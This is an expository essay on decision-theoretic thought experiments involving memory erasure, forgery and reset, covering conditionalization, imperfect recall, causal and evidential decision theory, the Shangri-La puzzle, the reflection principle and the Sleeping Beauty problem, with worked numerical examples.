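# Memory-Wiping Scenarios in Decision Theory: Acting When Your Memory May Have Been Altered

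## Acts, policies and the three ways a memory can be changed

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Most of the theory assumes that the agent remembers what it has learned and done. Philosophers, game theorists and writers on internet forums have devised thought experiments that drop this assumption. In these, a drug, an experimenter or a very powerful being tampers with the agent's memory. The agent may know that such tampering is possible, but it must still make a decision.

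Suppose Tom asks Ana for $10, saying he lent it to her yesterday at a clinic where she was taking part in a drug trial. Ana remembers no loan, but the drug sometimes removes a single event from a patient's memory without leaving a noticeable gap, so her lack of a memory does not settle whether the loan took place. She has to judge whether it did and decide whether to pay. If she had thought about this before taking the pill, she might also have asked for receipts or settled on a rule for requests like Tom's. Memory-wiping cases raise three questions: what to believe, what to do and what to arrange beforehand. An answer to one often makes some answers to the others harder to defend.

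### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana has heard Tom but has not yet searched her memory, and her credence that the loan took place is 0.5. She knows that the drug erases her memory of any given event with probability 1/4. That gives three possibilities: a loan that she remembers (0.375), a loan that the drug made her forget (0.125), and no loan (0.5).

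She then searches her memory and finds nothing. Under conditionalization, when she learns E, her new credence in X should equal her old credence in X given E, which is cr(X and E) / cr(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. Ana first drops to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, here a loan that she remembers. She then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The remaining possibilities sum to 0.625, so the factor is 1.6, and her credence in the loan becomes 0.2.

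The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose the goodwill Ana would lose by leaving a real debt unpaid is worth $60 to her. Refusing then has an expected value of 0.2 × (−$60) = −$12, while paying costs $10 whether or not the loan was real, so she should pay. If her memory could not be altered, her credence in the loan would be 0 and she should keep her money. The possibility of a wipe can therefore change which act is better, even though Ana has no sign that a wipe took place. If the drug removed fewer than one event in five, refusing would be better again.

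### Why conditionalization needs a memory that keeps

Ana could use the rule because she was only adding evidence. The rule runs into trouble when an agent loses evidence, because no later evidence can lower a credence of 1. If an agent has credence 1 in X, then cr(X and E) equals cr(E) for any E, so their ratio, which is the new credence in X, is again 1.

Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* illustrates the problem with a fair coin. You start with credence 0.5 in heads, see the coin land heads, and raise your credence to 1. Then you forget the result. It seems unreasonable to stay certain of something you no longer remember, and a credence of about 0.5 looks right, but conditionalization can't lower your credence from 1.

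Defenders of the rule can reply that it describes ideal agents, who never lose evidence. This is consistent, but it gives the rest of us no advice. A bolder reply accepts the odd verdict. According to Meacham, he and Wolfgang Schwarz have both argued that the inclination towards 0.5 comes from internalist or evidentialist intuitions, roughly the thought that rational belief depends only on what the agent has to go on now. They argue that those intuitions conflict with any rule that ties today's credences to yesterday's. Somebody who wants such a rule should therefore distrust the inclination towards 0.5.

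The remaining option is to change the rule. Ur-prior conditionalization starts from a fixed set of "ur-priors", which on one reading are the credences an agent should have with no evidence at all, and conditionalizes them on the evidence that the agent has *now*. In the coin case the present evidence includes the toss and leaves out the result, so the answer is 0.5. For stories about wiped memories this looks like the most useful of the three replies, since the agents in them are by design not ideal rememberers. It does ask the agent to know what its present evidence is, and a false memory makes that harder to say. (Is Ana's evidence that Tom walked past her, or only that she seems to remember it?)

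The threat of memory loss may be enough to cause problems for conditionalization, even if the agent forgets nothing. The book chapter *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012) counts stories involving only such a threat among the counterexamples to the rule. These threats also bear on the reflection principle, the norm of matching one's present credences to those one expects to hold later.

### Erasure, replacement and reset

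Memory tampering comes in three kinds, and they leave the victim with different things to reason from.

**Erasure** removes a memory and puts nothing in its place. Whatever Ana still remembers did happen, but having no memory of an event is weaker evidence that it didn't happen. How much weaker depends on how the wipe picks its target. The drug in the trial erased single events and left no gap, so her probability of having borrowed was 0.2. If it had erased the whole afternoon and left a noticeable gap, the gap would be equally likely with or without a loan, and finding it should leave her probability at 0.5. If somebody gave the drug only to borrowers, finding a gap would prove that she had borrowed.

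With **replacement**, a false memory takes the place of a true one. Ana clearly remembers Tom walking past her bed without stopping. Suppose the clinic plants exactly this scene in everyone who took a loan, and that she would also remember it if there had been no loan. She would then have the memory either way, so it favours neither history, and she should again stay at 0.5. A vivid memory can therefore be as uninformative as a blank. It may also give her no reason to suspect tampering. Anything she can work out depends on knowing the rule by which the clinic plants memories, which she may not.

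A **reset** returns the agent's whole mental state to an earlier point, so that the agent may face the same choice again. Suppose Ana pays Tom, the clinic resets her to the minute before he asked, and he asks again. She has the same evidence and credences as the first time, so she will reason the same way and, unless chance plays a part in her decision, do the same thing. A clock or a lighter wallet could reveal the reset, but if the clinic restores those too, she cannot tell the first request from the second. She can still know that resets happen, and so have some credence that this is the second request. How high that credence should be is disputed.

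### Forgetting a fact and losing track of one's own choices

Game theorists distinguish between perfect and imperfect recall. An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when in any of them. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines a player's experience as the sequence of information sets they have been through and the actions they have taken. A player has perfect recall if all the situations in each information set come with the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise. A player who has never seen the other side's cards can still have perfect recall, as long as they forget nothing they did see or do.

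Absent-mindedness is the special case in which two situations *on the same path* fall into one information set, so that the player cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from ordinary forgetfulness with two versions of matching pennies, a game of heads or tails against an opponent. In one, a player named Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day of the game, but he forgets which move he submitted, though he knows he submitted one. In the other, a penny lies heads up and Bob may turn it over. He sees heads, cannot remember whether he has already had his turn, and decides again. Erasing a fact produces ordinary forgetfulness. A reset that returns the agent to the same choice produces absent-mindedness, and so does an erasure that happens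 to remove all trace of an earlier turn.

The second kind also complicates expected-value calculations. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in the calculation to be independent of the acts. "This is my second turn" may fail that test, because whether a player gets a second turn can depend on what it did in the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention giving up expected-value maximization in such situations as a possible solution, but don't commit to it.

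The player is usually not allowed to use notes or other devices to keep information it would otherwise lose. The player need not be a forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein point to an interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell in which the "player" is an organisation whose members share the same interests but cannot keep each other informed.

### When the best policy and the best act come apart

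A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state of information the agent may be in. It must assign the same thing in situations the agent cannot tell apart, and it also covers situations the agent will never reach if it follows the policy. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected value, calculated before anything has happened. In act-by-act choice, the agent decides once it is in a situation, taking the action with the highest expected value given everything it believes at that point.

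The difference hardly matters for an agent with perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the standard result that such an agent's policy is best ex ante exactly when the agent never reaches a point where it would rather continue differently. This equivalence can fail for an agent that will lose information. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with a two-branch tree, which Halpern and Pass (2016) call "match nature" in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. The version below uses a coin for nature's move and dollars for the payoffs.

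A fair coin lands, and Ana sees the result. She may stop and take $2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and must then bet on what it was. After heads, a bet on heads pays $3 and a bet on tails loses $6. After tails, a bet on heads loses $2 and a bet on tails pays $4. These are the policies worth comparing:

| Policy | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
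| Always stop | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Stop on heads, go on with tails, bet tails | $2 | $4 | $3 |
| Go on with heads, stop on tails, bet heads | $3 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Always go on, bet heads | $3 | −$2 | $0.50 |
| Always go on, bet tails | −$6 | $4 | −$1 |

Before the toss, the second policy is best. Suppose the coin then lands heads. Ana has done nothing wrong and her tastes have not changed, yet the plan gives her $2, while going on and betting heads would give her $3. She can see that the coin did not land tails, so what she could lose after tails no longer matters to her. The ex ante calculation must include that loss, because she won't remember the result when she bets and so must follow the same instruction in both branches. If she could remember it, she could follow a different instruction in each branch, and no conflict would arise.

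Halpern and Pass doubt that the game, as described, allows Ana to act on her change of mind. If she switches to betting heads after seeing heads, but would have stuck with betting tails after seeing tails, she acts differently in two situations that she supposedly cannot tell apart. Her revised plan has preserved the result of the toss despite the erasure. If only the original plan survives and she goes on after seeing heads, she recalls at the bet that she meant to go on only after tails, infers that the coin landed tails, bets on tails and loses $6. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that a complete model must specify when the agent decides and how far she can use what she knows now to influence what she does later. Memory-wiping stories often leave this out, and some disagreements about them may be about how to fill it in.

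Remembering the plan is useful even when the agent forgets how the coin landed. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after tails to −$6 for a bet on heads and $3 for a bet on tails, which makes the two branches mirror images. An agent that forgot both the coin toss and its plan could not work out which bet it had intended, so a prudent one might stop for $2 however the coin landed. An agent that remembers its plan can still expect $2.50.

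We can also put a number on the answer to Ana's third question. If she were allowed a note of the result, she would win $3 after heads and $4 after tails, an average of $3.50. In the original game, a note is therefore worth up to 50 cents to her before the toss. Without one, she might look for a way to bind herself to the best policy. Or she might be the sort of agent who follows it even after learning facts that make it costly, as defenders of updateless choice recommend.

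### Causes, evidence and predictors

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose an act based on what it would bring about. In CDT, the probabilities of outcomes may depend on the act, but this dependence is "causal rather than merely evidential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. On this view, an act can be a better choice because it is evidence of something good, even if the act does nothing to cause it.

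An agent whose memory is reset may face the same decision repeatedly without being able to tell. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain what CDT and EDT each imply for such an agent. A CDT agent assumes that departing from its policy now leaves its choices on the other occasions unchanged, whereas an EDT agent takes a departure now as evidence that it departs in the same way every time.

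Suppose Ana knows that Tom will ask twice, with a reset in between, and will give her $30 at the end if she paid $10 both times. EDT recommends paying, because paying twice gains her $10 and refusing twice gains her nothing. CDT's advice depends on what she expects to do on the other occasion. If she expects to pay then, she should pay now. If she expects to refuse, paying now loses her $10, so a policy of refusing passes CDT's test even though paying both times would leave her better off. Tewolde and colleagues show that in games without absent-mindedness, a policy passes CDT's test if and only if it passes EDT's.

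CDT and EDT can recommend different choices even when the agent's memory is intact, if the agent faces a predictor that reliably forecasts its choice and acts on the forecast. Forum texts call this predictor Omega. The choice comes too late to cause the forecast, so CDT treats the forecast as fixed, while EDT treats the choice as evidence of what the forecast was. A predictor may also respond to what the agent *would* do in a situation that never arises. In that case the agent's whole policy matters, including the parts it never carries out.

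Tewolde and colleagues list prediction by simulation among the situations that imperfect recall can model. A predictor simulates the agent to forecast what it will do, so the agent acts once in the simulation and once in reality. The real agent generally has no access to what the simulated one knew.

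## Shangri-La: when only the other path would have changed your memory

A memory can stop supporting a belief even though nobody has tampered with it. Frank Arntzenius argued for this in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), using a story about Shangri-La. By law, travellers may enter only if, once inside, they no longer know which path they took. To satisfy the law, you and the guardians agree that they will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you take the Path by the Mountains and keep your memories. If it lands tails, you take the Path by the Sea, and as you enter, the guardians replace your memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. You know all this before you set out.

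Suppose the coin lands heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2. On the way you see mountains, which you would not see after tails, so your credence rises to 1. You then walk through the gate with your memory intact. Arntzenius argues that your credence should nonetheless fall back to 1/2.

His reason is that you would now remember the mountains whichever way the coin had landed. You know this, so the memory can't help you tell which path you took, and your only other evidence is that the coin was fair. Your memory is genuine, but a false one would seem the same to you. The argument assumes that you remember the guardians' rules. Spohn (2017) points out in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* that a traveller who had forgotten them should conclude that she came by the Mountains, whether or not she did.

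Under conditionalization, your credence in the path you took should instead stay at 1, because you learn nothing about your path at the gate. You also still have your memory, so the trouble can't be blamed on a missing one, as it could in Meacham's example of the forgotten coin toss. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, adds that complete certainty isn't the cause either, since if you had been only 0.99 sure while on the path, you would have to stay at 0.99. A defender might say that the rule covers only gains in evidence, but Hedden replies that we would then need another rule for losses. *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2004) disputes the limits Arntzenius claimed to have found, and *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping* (McCutcheon 2012) also argues against him in a further defence of conditionalization.

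### The reflection principle

The story also makes trouble for the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If you suppose that you will later have credence n in X, your credence in X on that supposition should already be n:

cr_now(X | cr_later(X) = n) = n

It is often sensible to adopt a belief now if you know you will hold it later. Hedden imagines an envelope on your desk with the results of your blood tests. If you know that reading them will make you optimistic about your health, you should be optimistic before you open the envelope.

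Suppose you are still on the mountain path and your credence in heads is 1. If you accept Arntzenius's argument, you are also certain that your credence will be 1/2 once you are inside. Supposing something you are already certain of changes nothing, so your credence in heads, given that your later credence will be 1/2, is still 1. By the reflection principle it should be 1/2, which means you should doubt you are in the mountains while you are looking at them. Before the toss there was no conflict, because your credence was 1/2 and you expected it to be 1/2 on arrival.

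Philosophers already knew that the principle needed exceptions. Somebody who expects to get drunk tonight and overrate her driving should not trust that opinion now. Somebody eating cereal has no reason to doubt that she is eating it just because she will have forgotten it in ten years. Hedden considers a modified principle that makes an exception when you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. It is less clear that this exception covers Shangri-La, because you forget nothing at the gate. You lose evidence only in the sense that you can no longer rely on a memory you still have.

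Van Fraassen suggested another solution, which Arntzenius discusses in the same paper. On arrival your credence would become completely vague, covering the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of settling at 1/2. Your earlier certainty falls within that range, so you would not have expected to contradict it. Arntzenius replies by imagining two people who travel together. One never looks at the scenery, and the guardians leave her memory alone, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The other looks. Once they are inside, neither knows anything useful about the coin except that it was fair, and it would be odd if only the one who looked at the scenery now lacked a definite credence. The reply is persuasive here because both travellers can base a credence of 1/2 on the coin's fairness. It would be weaker if the guardians chose the path in some way that neither traveller could assign a probability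 to.

### How much a possible forgery takes away from a memory

The guardians forge a memory for everyone who comes by the Sea. In a footnote, Arntzenius also considers memory devices that work only by chance. Bayes' rule shows how much a memory is worth when such a device is around. Let E be an event you seem to remember. Let h be the probability that you have this memory if E happened, and f the probability that you have a forged memory of E if it did not. Then

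P(E | memory) = P(E)h / (P(E)h + P(not-E)f)

The top line is the probability of having a true memory of E. The bottom line is the probability of having a memory of E at all, true or forged. With a fair coin P(E) is 1/2, and since Mountain travellers always keep their memories, h is 1. That leaves f:

| Chance that a Sea traveller gets a forged memory (f) | Credence in the Mountains, given the memory |
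|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

We can derive the middle figure by imagining 200 travellers. A hundred come by the Mountains and remember them. Of the hundred who come by the Sea, ten get a forged memory of the Mountains. So 110 people remember the Mountains, and 100 of them came that way.

A small risk of forgery therefore lowers your credence only slightly when both paths were equally likely, but much more when the remembered event was improbable. If the guardians sent only one traveller in a hundred by the Mountains, a forgery rate of 0.01 would lower your credence to about 0.5. The ratio of h to f also matters more than either number alone. If a device preserves half of the true memories and forges a memory in half of the other cases, your memory is as worthless as evidence as it is when both numbers are 1.

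Most of the dispute about Shangri-La is over which value of P(E) to use in the formula. The table uses 1/2, your credence before you set out. On the path, however, your credence was 1. With P(E) = 1, the result is 1 for any f, so the guardians' forgeries make no difference. Someone can therefore accept Bayes' rule and still reject Arntzenius's answer.

### Selling a ticket inside the gate

The drop to 1/2 can cost you money. Suppose that before the toss somebody gives you a ticket that pays $100 if you go by the Mountains. On the mountain path, you value it at $100. Inside Shangri-La, with a credence of 1/2, you value it at $50 and would sell it for that.

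| | You came by the Mountains | You came by the Sea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Keep the ticket | $100 | $0 | $50 |

Selling costs you $50 if you came by the Mountains and gets you $50 for a worthless ticket if you came by the Sea, so the price is fair on average. A traveller who took her memory at face value would pay $90 for a second ticket, gaining $10 after heads and losing $90 after tails, for an average loss of $40.

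A buyer can exploit you only if he knows which path you took. He could then offer $50 only to Mountain travellers and make $50 each time. You could protect yourself if you knew how he picked his customers, since the offer would tell you that you came by the Mountains. A buyer who makes everyone the same offer can't count on a profit, because you accept only offers that are at least fair at a credence of 1/2, and those don't lose you money on average across the two branches.

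A trader who accompanies you can guarantee that you lose money. On the mountain path, he sells you a ticket for $99, which looks like a gain of $1. Inside, he buys it back for $51, a dollar more than you now think it is worth, so you lose $48. He must hide the first trade from you, because learning that you paid $99 would reveal your path. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they have used Dutch books to argue for both conditionalization and reflection.

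*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) replies that the Dutch book argument for reflection works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the agent's credences. Without that assumption, an agent who violates reflection but follows conditionalization is safe from a sure loss. This doesn't help you much in Shangri-La, since dropping your credence from 1 to 1/2 violates conditionalization too, and the same paper argues that agents who update by some other rule remain exposed. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs also treats the two arguments differently, holding that a Dutch book against someone who violates conditionalization reveals real incoherence, while one against someone who violates reflection reveals only self-doubt. According to Hedden, Anna Mahtani has published a rebuttal of that distinction.

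Hedden rejects both arguments. He compares the person on the path and the person inside the gate to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Buying the ticket looks good to you on the path whatever you do later, and selling it looks good to you inside the gate whatever you did earlier. Two prisoners can end up worse off without either being irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one person at two times. The comparison works only if your earlier and later selves are relevantly like two people, so he needs a separate argument for that.

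### Hedden: only present evidence counts

He calls his view time-slice rationality. On this view, what you ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times. Your opinions about your own past or future beliefs play the same role as your opinions about anyone else's beliefs. Your past can matter only through the traces it has left in your present state of mind.

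In one of Hedden's arguments, a teletransporter in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as either of them. Yet if the copy in Los Angeles learns something new, she can work out what to believe without settling that question. But conditionalization links her credences to those of the woman in New York only if they are the same person. Hedden concludes that a rule of rationality should depend on a person's evidence and not on facts about personal identity.

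His replacement for conditionalization is close to Meacham's ur-prior rule, with a single rational set of credences as the starting point. In Shangri-La, your present evidence consists of the rules and a memory you would have either way, so your credence in heads should be 1/2. For someone who only gains evidence, the rule gives the same results as ordinary conditionalization.

The view that past beliefs don't count has trouble with Hedden's example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. If a body of evidence allowed several different opinions, it would be hard on this view to say what Frank was doing wrong. Hedden's preferred answer is that each body of total evidence supports exactly one state of belief. Many philosophers reject this, and he offers only preliminary considerations in its favour.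 His fallback is that Frank's mistake is being *disposed* to drop his opinions for no reason, but this may still permit some large swings in opinion.

Someone could also accept that only a traveller's present state counts and still object to the credence of 1/2. Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is itself a mental state. On that view, a Mountain traveller who really remembers the mountains might be in a different state from a Sea traveller who only seems to, and so might have better evidence. Hedden answers that you stop knowing your path when you enter. If you kept your belief about it, you could easily have been wrong, because you would have believed the same thing had the coin landed the other way.

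### Schwarz: why change your mind if you learn nothing?

Wolfgang Schwarz argued against the drop to 1/2 in a 2008 blog post, *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. He agrees that you can't *infer* your path from your memory. But just before the gate you were certain of heads and knew exactly what you would experience inside. You learn nothing relevant when you then have those experiences, so he sees no reason for you to change your mind so drastically. He claims only that staying certain isn't irrational, which is enough to contradict the view that your present evidence alone determines what you should believe.

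To make the idea more attractive, Schwarz describes two robots that pick up tennis balls and put them into baskets. Each stores the positions of balls and baskets in a register, and neither can examine its own past judgments. The Conservative robot keeps an entry until it receives evidence against it. The Cartesian robot erases the register at every moment and refills it from its sensors, so it loses a basket's position when it turns away. The Conservative robot will obviously collect more balls, and Schwarz doubts that its way of forming beliefs is irrational. One reader asked why the contents of the register shouldn't count as present evidence. If they do, someone who bases belief on present evidence alone can also prefer the Conservative robot. The robots also work in ordinary conditions, where stored information is usually correct and nobody has warned them about forgeries.

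The traveller who comes by the Sea is a harder case for Schwarz. In a follow-up post, *What if I went by the Sea?*, he distinguishes two things the guardians might do. If they give her vivid images of mountains but leave her belief about her path alone, she should ignore the images and stay sure that she came by the Sea. (It's hard to see how that would satisfy the guardians' law.) If they also implant the belief that she came by the Mountains, his principle leads her to be certain of something false.

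Suppose the coin has a 9:1 bias towards tails and the guardians implant beliefs. Travellers who follow Schwarz's principle will all bet that they came by the Mountains, and 90% of them will lose. If each pays $90 for the $100 ticket, the average loss is $80. A traveller who went by her present evidence would value the ticket at $10. Schwarz concedes that going by present evidence is better for recovering from an implanted belief, though he finds it unsurprising that people with irrational beliefs lose bets. He also suggests that a traveller who is certain she came by the Mountains might still refuse to bet. If she follows EDT, she may reason that she makes the same bet in the cases where she came by the Sea.

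A variation by David Chalmers makes the disagreement easier to measure. A second coin lands inside the gate, and on tails the guardians swap your memories and beliefs for those of the other path. Both coins have a 9:1 bias towards tails. The probability of coming by the Sea and ending up with mountain memories is 0.81, and the probability of coming by the Mountains and keeping them is 0.01. Going by the memory alone, your credence in the Mountains should be 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. Schwarz accepts that figure for someone who slept through the journey. But if you were awake and saw the mountains, he thinks you may keep your earlier belief, with a credence near 100%, and conclude that the second coin landed heads.

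Even Schwarz gives up the implanted belief if the guardians *always* swap memories. You couldn't then have come by the Mountains and still remember them, so as long as you trust the rules, you have to conclude that you came by the Sea.

### Weatherson: remembered facts as evidence

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, accepts that the Mountain traveller should doubt her memory but denies that only present evidence counts. He calls the traveller Hugh and gives him a hidden camera in his glasses, so that a friend, Laurie, can watch the journey on a distant screen. The guardians can't alter Laurie's memory. Both see the same scenery, but that night Laurie can be sure that Hugh came by the Mountains, while Hugh apparently can't. The easy explanation is that evidence consists of what people seem to remember now, and that Laurie's apparent memories are more reliable than Hugh's.

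Weatherson offers a different explanation. When you come to know a fact, the fact itself becomes part of your evidence, and memory preserves it. He tentatively sets three conditions for this: you knew the fact at the earlier time, you have received no significant evidence against it since, and you have no good reason to distrust your ability to preserve information. Laurie meets all three conditions, but Hugh fails the last because the guardians told him about the coin and the forgeries.

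Weatherson's main argument uses a longer version of the story. Attendants offer each visitor toast with either Vegemite or Marmite. Vegemite eaters go by the Mountains and keep their memories. Marmite eaters face the coin, and those who go by the Sea get false memories of the mountains, of choosing Vegemite and of always having preferred it. Sati chose Vegemite, and an attendant tells her about the practice only after she arrives. Joe chose Marmite and came by the Sea, so he now seems to remember the same things as Sati. Weatherson thinks Sati knows which way she came but Joe shouldn't be confident which way he did. Yet if evidence depended only on a person's present state, they would have the same evidence and should believe the same things.

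Hedden could reply that Joe should be as confident as Sati and is simply unlucky. He says something similar about a person whose experiences and memories a demon keeps changing. Her beliefs should change with them, which is unfortunate but not irrational. The example can also be a problem for Weatherson. Suppose four visitors in five choose Marmite. Out of ten visitors, two will then truly remember choosing Vegemite, and four will falsely remember it. The forged-memory formula implies that Sati's credence that she chose Vegemite should be 1/3. Weatherson says that her knowledge doesn't rest on forgeries being improbable. Unless he counts these numbers as a reason for her to distrust her memory, his view allows her to stay certain after hearing them, which is hard to accept.

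Some of Weatherson's other arguments don't involve tampering. If you needed a reason to think your memory reliable before you could use it, you would have to rely on memory to get that reason. He also describes a mathematician who uses a theorem in a proof but no longer has the theorem's own proof in mind. The mathematician seems to know his result by reasoning alone, but if his evidence were only that he *seems to remember* the theorem, that knowledge would depend partly on a fact about his psychology. These arguments make it plausible that we don't normally infer the past from how it now seems to us, but they don't settle what to do once someone has warned us about forgeries. Weatherson admits that he can't yet explain why such a warning matters if the role of memory is to preserve evidence we already have.

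### Spohn: returning to an earlier credence

Neither Weatherson nor Schwarz gives a general rule for what should happen to the rest of a person's beliefs when she forgets something. Spohn proposes one. He treats forgetting as something that happens to us, neither rational nor irrational, and asks how the rest of our credences should adjust. Suppose forgetting changes your credences in the possible answers F to some question. For any other proposition A, your new credence should be

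P′(A) = the sum, over all answers F, of P(A | F) × P′(F)

Your credence in A *given* each answer stays the same, and only the weights of the answers change. Say you are 95% sure that your bus leaves at 11 and 5% sure that it leaves at 10. You expect to get a seat with probability 0.8 on the 11 o'clock bus and 0.4 on the 10 o'clock bus, so your credence in getting a seat is 0.78. If you then forget the time and think both answers equally likely, your new credence should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Spohn's main reason for the rule is that it changes your other beliefs as little as possible.

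The rule doesn't settle Shangri-La, because it takes the new weights as given and the dispute is about what those weights should be. It also requires you to have had some credence in every answer beforehand, but on the mountain path your credence in the Sea was 0. Spohn therefore adds the principle that you should adopt your earlier credences, as far as you know them, if you think you were better informed then, and keep your present ones if you think you are better informed now.

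Inside the gate, you know that you were better informed on the path and that you were certain which path it was, but you don't know whether you were certain of the Mountains or of the Sea. Your credence should therefore be a mixture of the two, weighted by how likely you think you are to have taken each path. You can take those weights from your credences before the toss, which you still remember, so your credence in each path should be 1/2. The same method works if the coin isn't fair. If you had started with a credence of 0.7 in the Mountains, you should return to 0.7, and if you had forgotten your starting credence, Spohn thinks that your new one could be anything.

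Spohn amends the reflection principle in the same way. On his version, you should adopt your expected future credence if you regard the change as an improvement, and ignore it if you regard it as a loss. So on the mountain path, you can foresee that your credence will drop to 1/2 and still be certain now that you are travelling by the Mountains. The only dissenter from the 1/2 answer he knows of is Patrick Hawley, who argues that you lose no information at the gate and so should still believe that you came by the Mountains. Spohn grants that you lose no information, but thinks Hawley neglects what you know about how you came to have your beliefs. Spohn acknowledges a gap in his own analysis, which is that his principles compare two states at a time, while the journey has three, with a gain in information followed by a loss.

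### Choosing your later credence before or after the toss

In 2022 Schwarz returned to the problem in *Shangri La Variations*, this time letting you choose in advance how confident you will be inside the gate. In the important versions, the gate removes any influence of your earlier beliefs about the path, so you must have the same credence whichever way you came. You want that credence to be as accurate as possible.

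We can measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. If your later credence that you came by the Mountains is x, the error is (1 − x)² if you did and x² if you came by the Sea. Before the toss, the expected error is ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/2. Once you are on the mountain path, only (1 − x)² matters, and it is smallest at x = 1. So the best plan is to be unsure if you choose before the toss, and certain if you choose on the path. In Ana's bet on the forgotten coin, too, the plan that was best beforehand looks like a mistake once she has seen how the coin landed.

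To decide which plan is rational, Schwarz considers a robot making the same journey. He thinks we should judge its design by the credences of a rational agent who has no information yet about how things turned out. By that standard, the robot should become unsure which path it took. He suggests that an epistemically *ideal* agent would keep her knowledge of the path, while a merely *rational* agent would lose it. This brings him closer to Arntzenius than he was in 2008. He accepts the odd result that, on the mountain path, you should plan to update irrationally, because you have information that the standard of rationality leaves out.

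The ticket creates the same conflict in dollars. Before the toss, you gain by promising to sell it for $51, since keeping it is worth only $50 on average. Once you are on the mountain path, you would pay up to $49 to get out of the promise.

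## Sleeping Beauty: bets made by someone whose earlier waking was erased

The experimenters in the Sleeping Beauty problem erase Beauty's memory of a whole waking, including any bet she made during it, whereas the guardians of Shangri-La forge a memory. On Sunday evening the experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until Wednesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room shows which day it is. She knows all this in advance. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

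Spohn traces the problem to Piccione and Rubinstein's work on imperfect recall. Adam Elga introduced it to philosophers in 2000 and answered 1/3. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, sets out Elga's reasoning. If the coin landed tails, Beauty's Monday and Tuesday wakings feel the same to her, so she should think them equally likely. If she is told that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet deserves a credence of 1/2. So "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" must also be equally likely. All three possible wakings are then equally likely, and only one of them follows heads, so her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

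David Lewis answered 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes. Frank Arntzenius pointed out that Lewis also has to assume that she has lost no relevant information since Sunday.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirders (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
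| Halfers (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

### Four ways to value the same bet

Suppose that at every waking the experimenters offer Beauty a bet. She loses $15 if the coin landed heads and wins $10 if it landed tails. They settle all bets on Wednesday, so she can't tell from the money she has whether she has already bet. On Sunday she can calculate the ex ante value of always accepting. After heads she loses $15 once, and after tails she wins $10 twice, so the value is 0.5 × (−$15) + 0.5 × $20 = $2.50, and she should want to accept.

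Once she wakes, the calculation depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. As with Tom's two requests, CDT holds her choice on the other day fixed, so accepting now means losing $15 on heads or gaining $10 on tails. The EDT calculation assumes that she accepts both times, so the gain on tails is $20. The table also shows the results for a $30 loss on heads.

| | Heads loses $15 | Heads loses $30 |
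|---|---|---|
| Policy of accepting, valued on Sunday | +$2.50 | −$5.00 |
| Thirder with CDT | ⅓(−15) + ⅔(10) = +$1.67 | ⅓(−30) + ⅔(10) = −$3.33 |
| Halfer with CDT | ½(−15) + ½(10) = −$2.50 | ½(−30) + ½(10) = −$10.00 |
| Halfer with EDT | ½(−15) + ½(20) = +$2.50 | ½(−30) + ½(20) = −$5.00 |
| Thirder with EDT | ⅓(−15) + ⅔(20) = +$8.33 | ⅓(−30) + ⅔(20) = +$3.33 |

A halfer who uses CDT turns down the $15 bet, which is worth taking, because she doesn't count the second waking. A thirder who uses EDT accepts the $30 bet, which isn't worth taking, because she counts the second waking twice. It raises her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and it also raises the gain she calculates for tails from $10 to $20.

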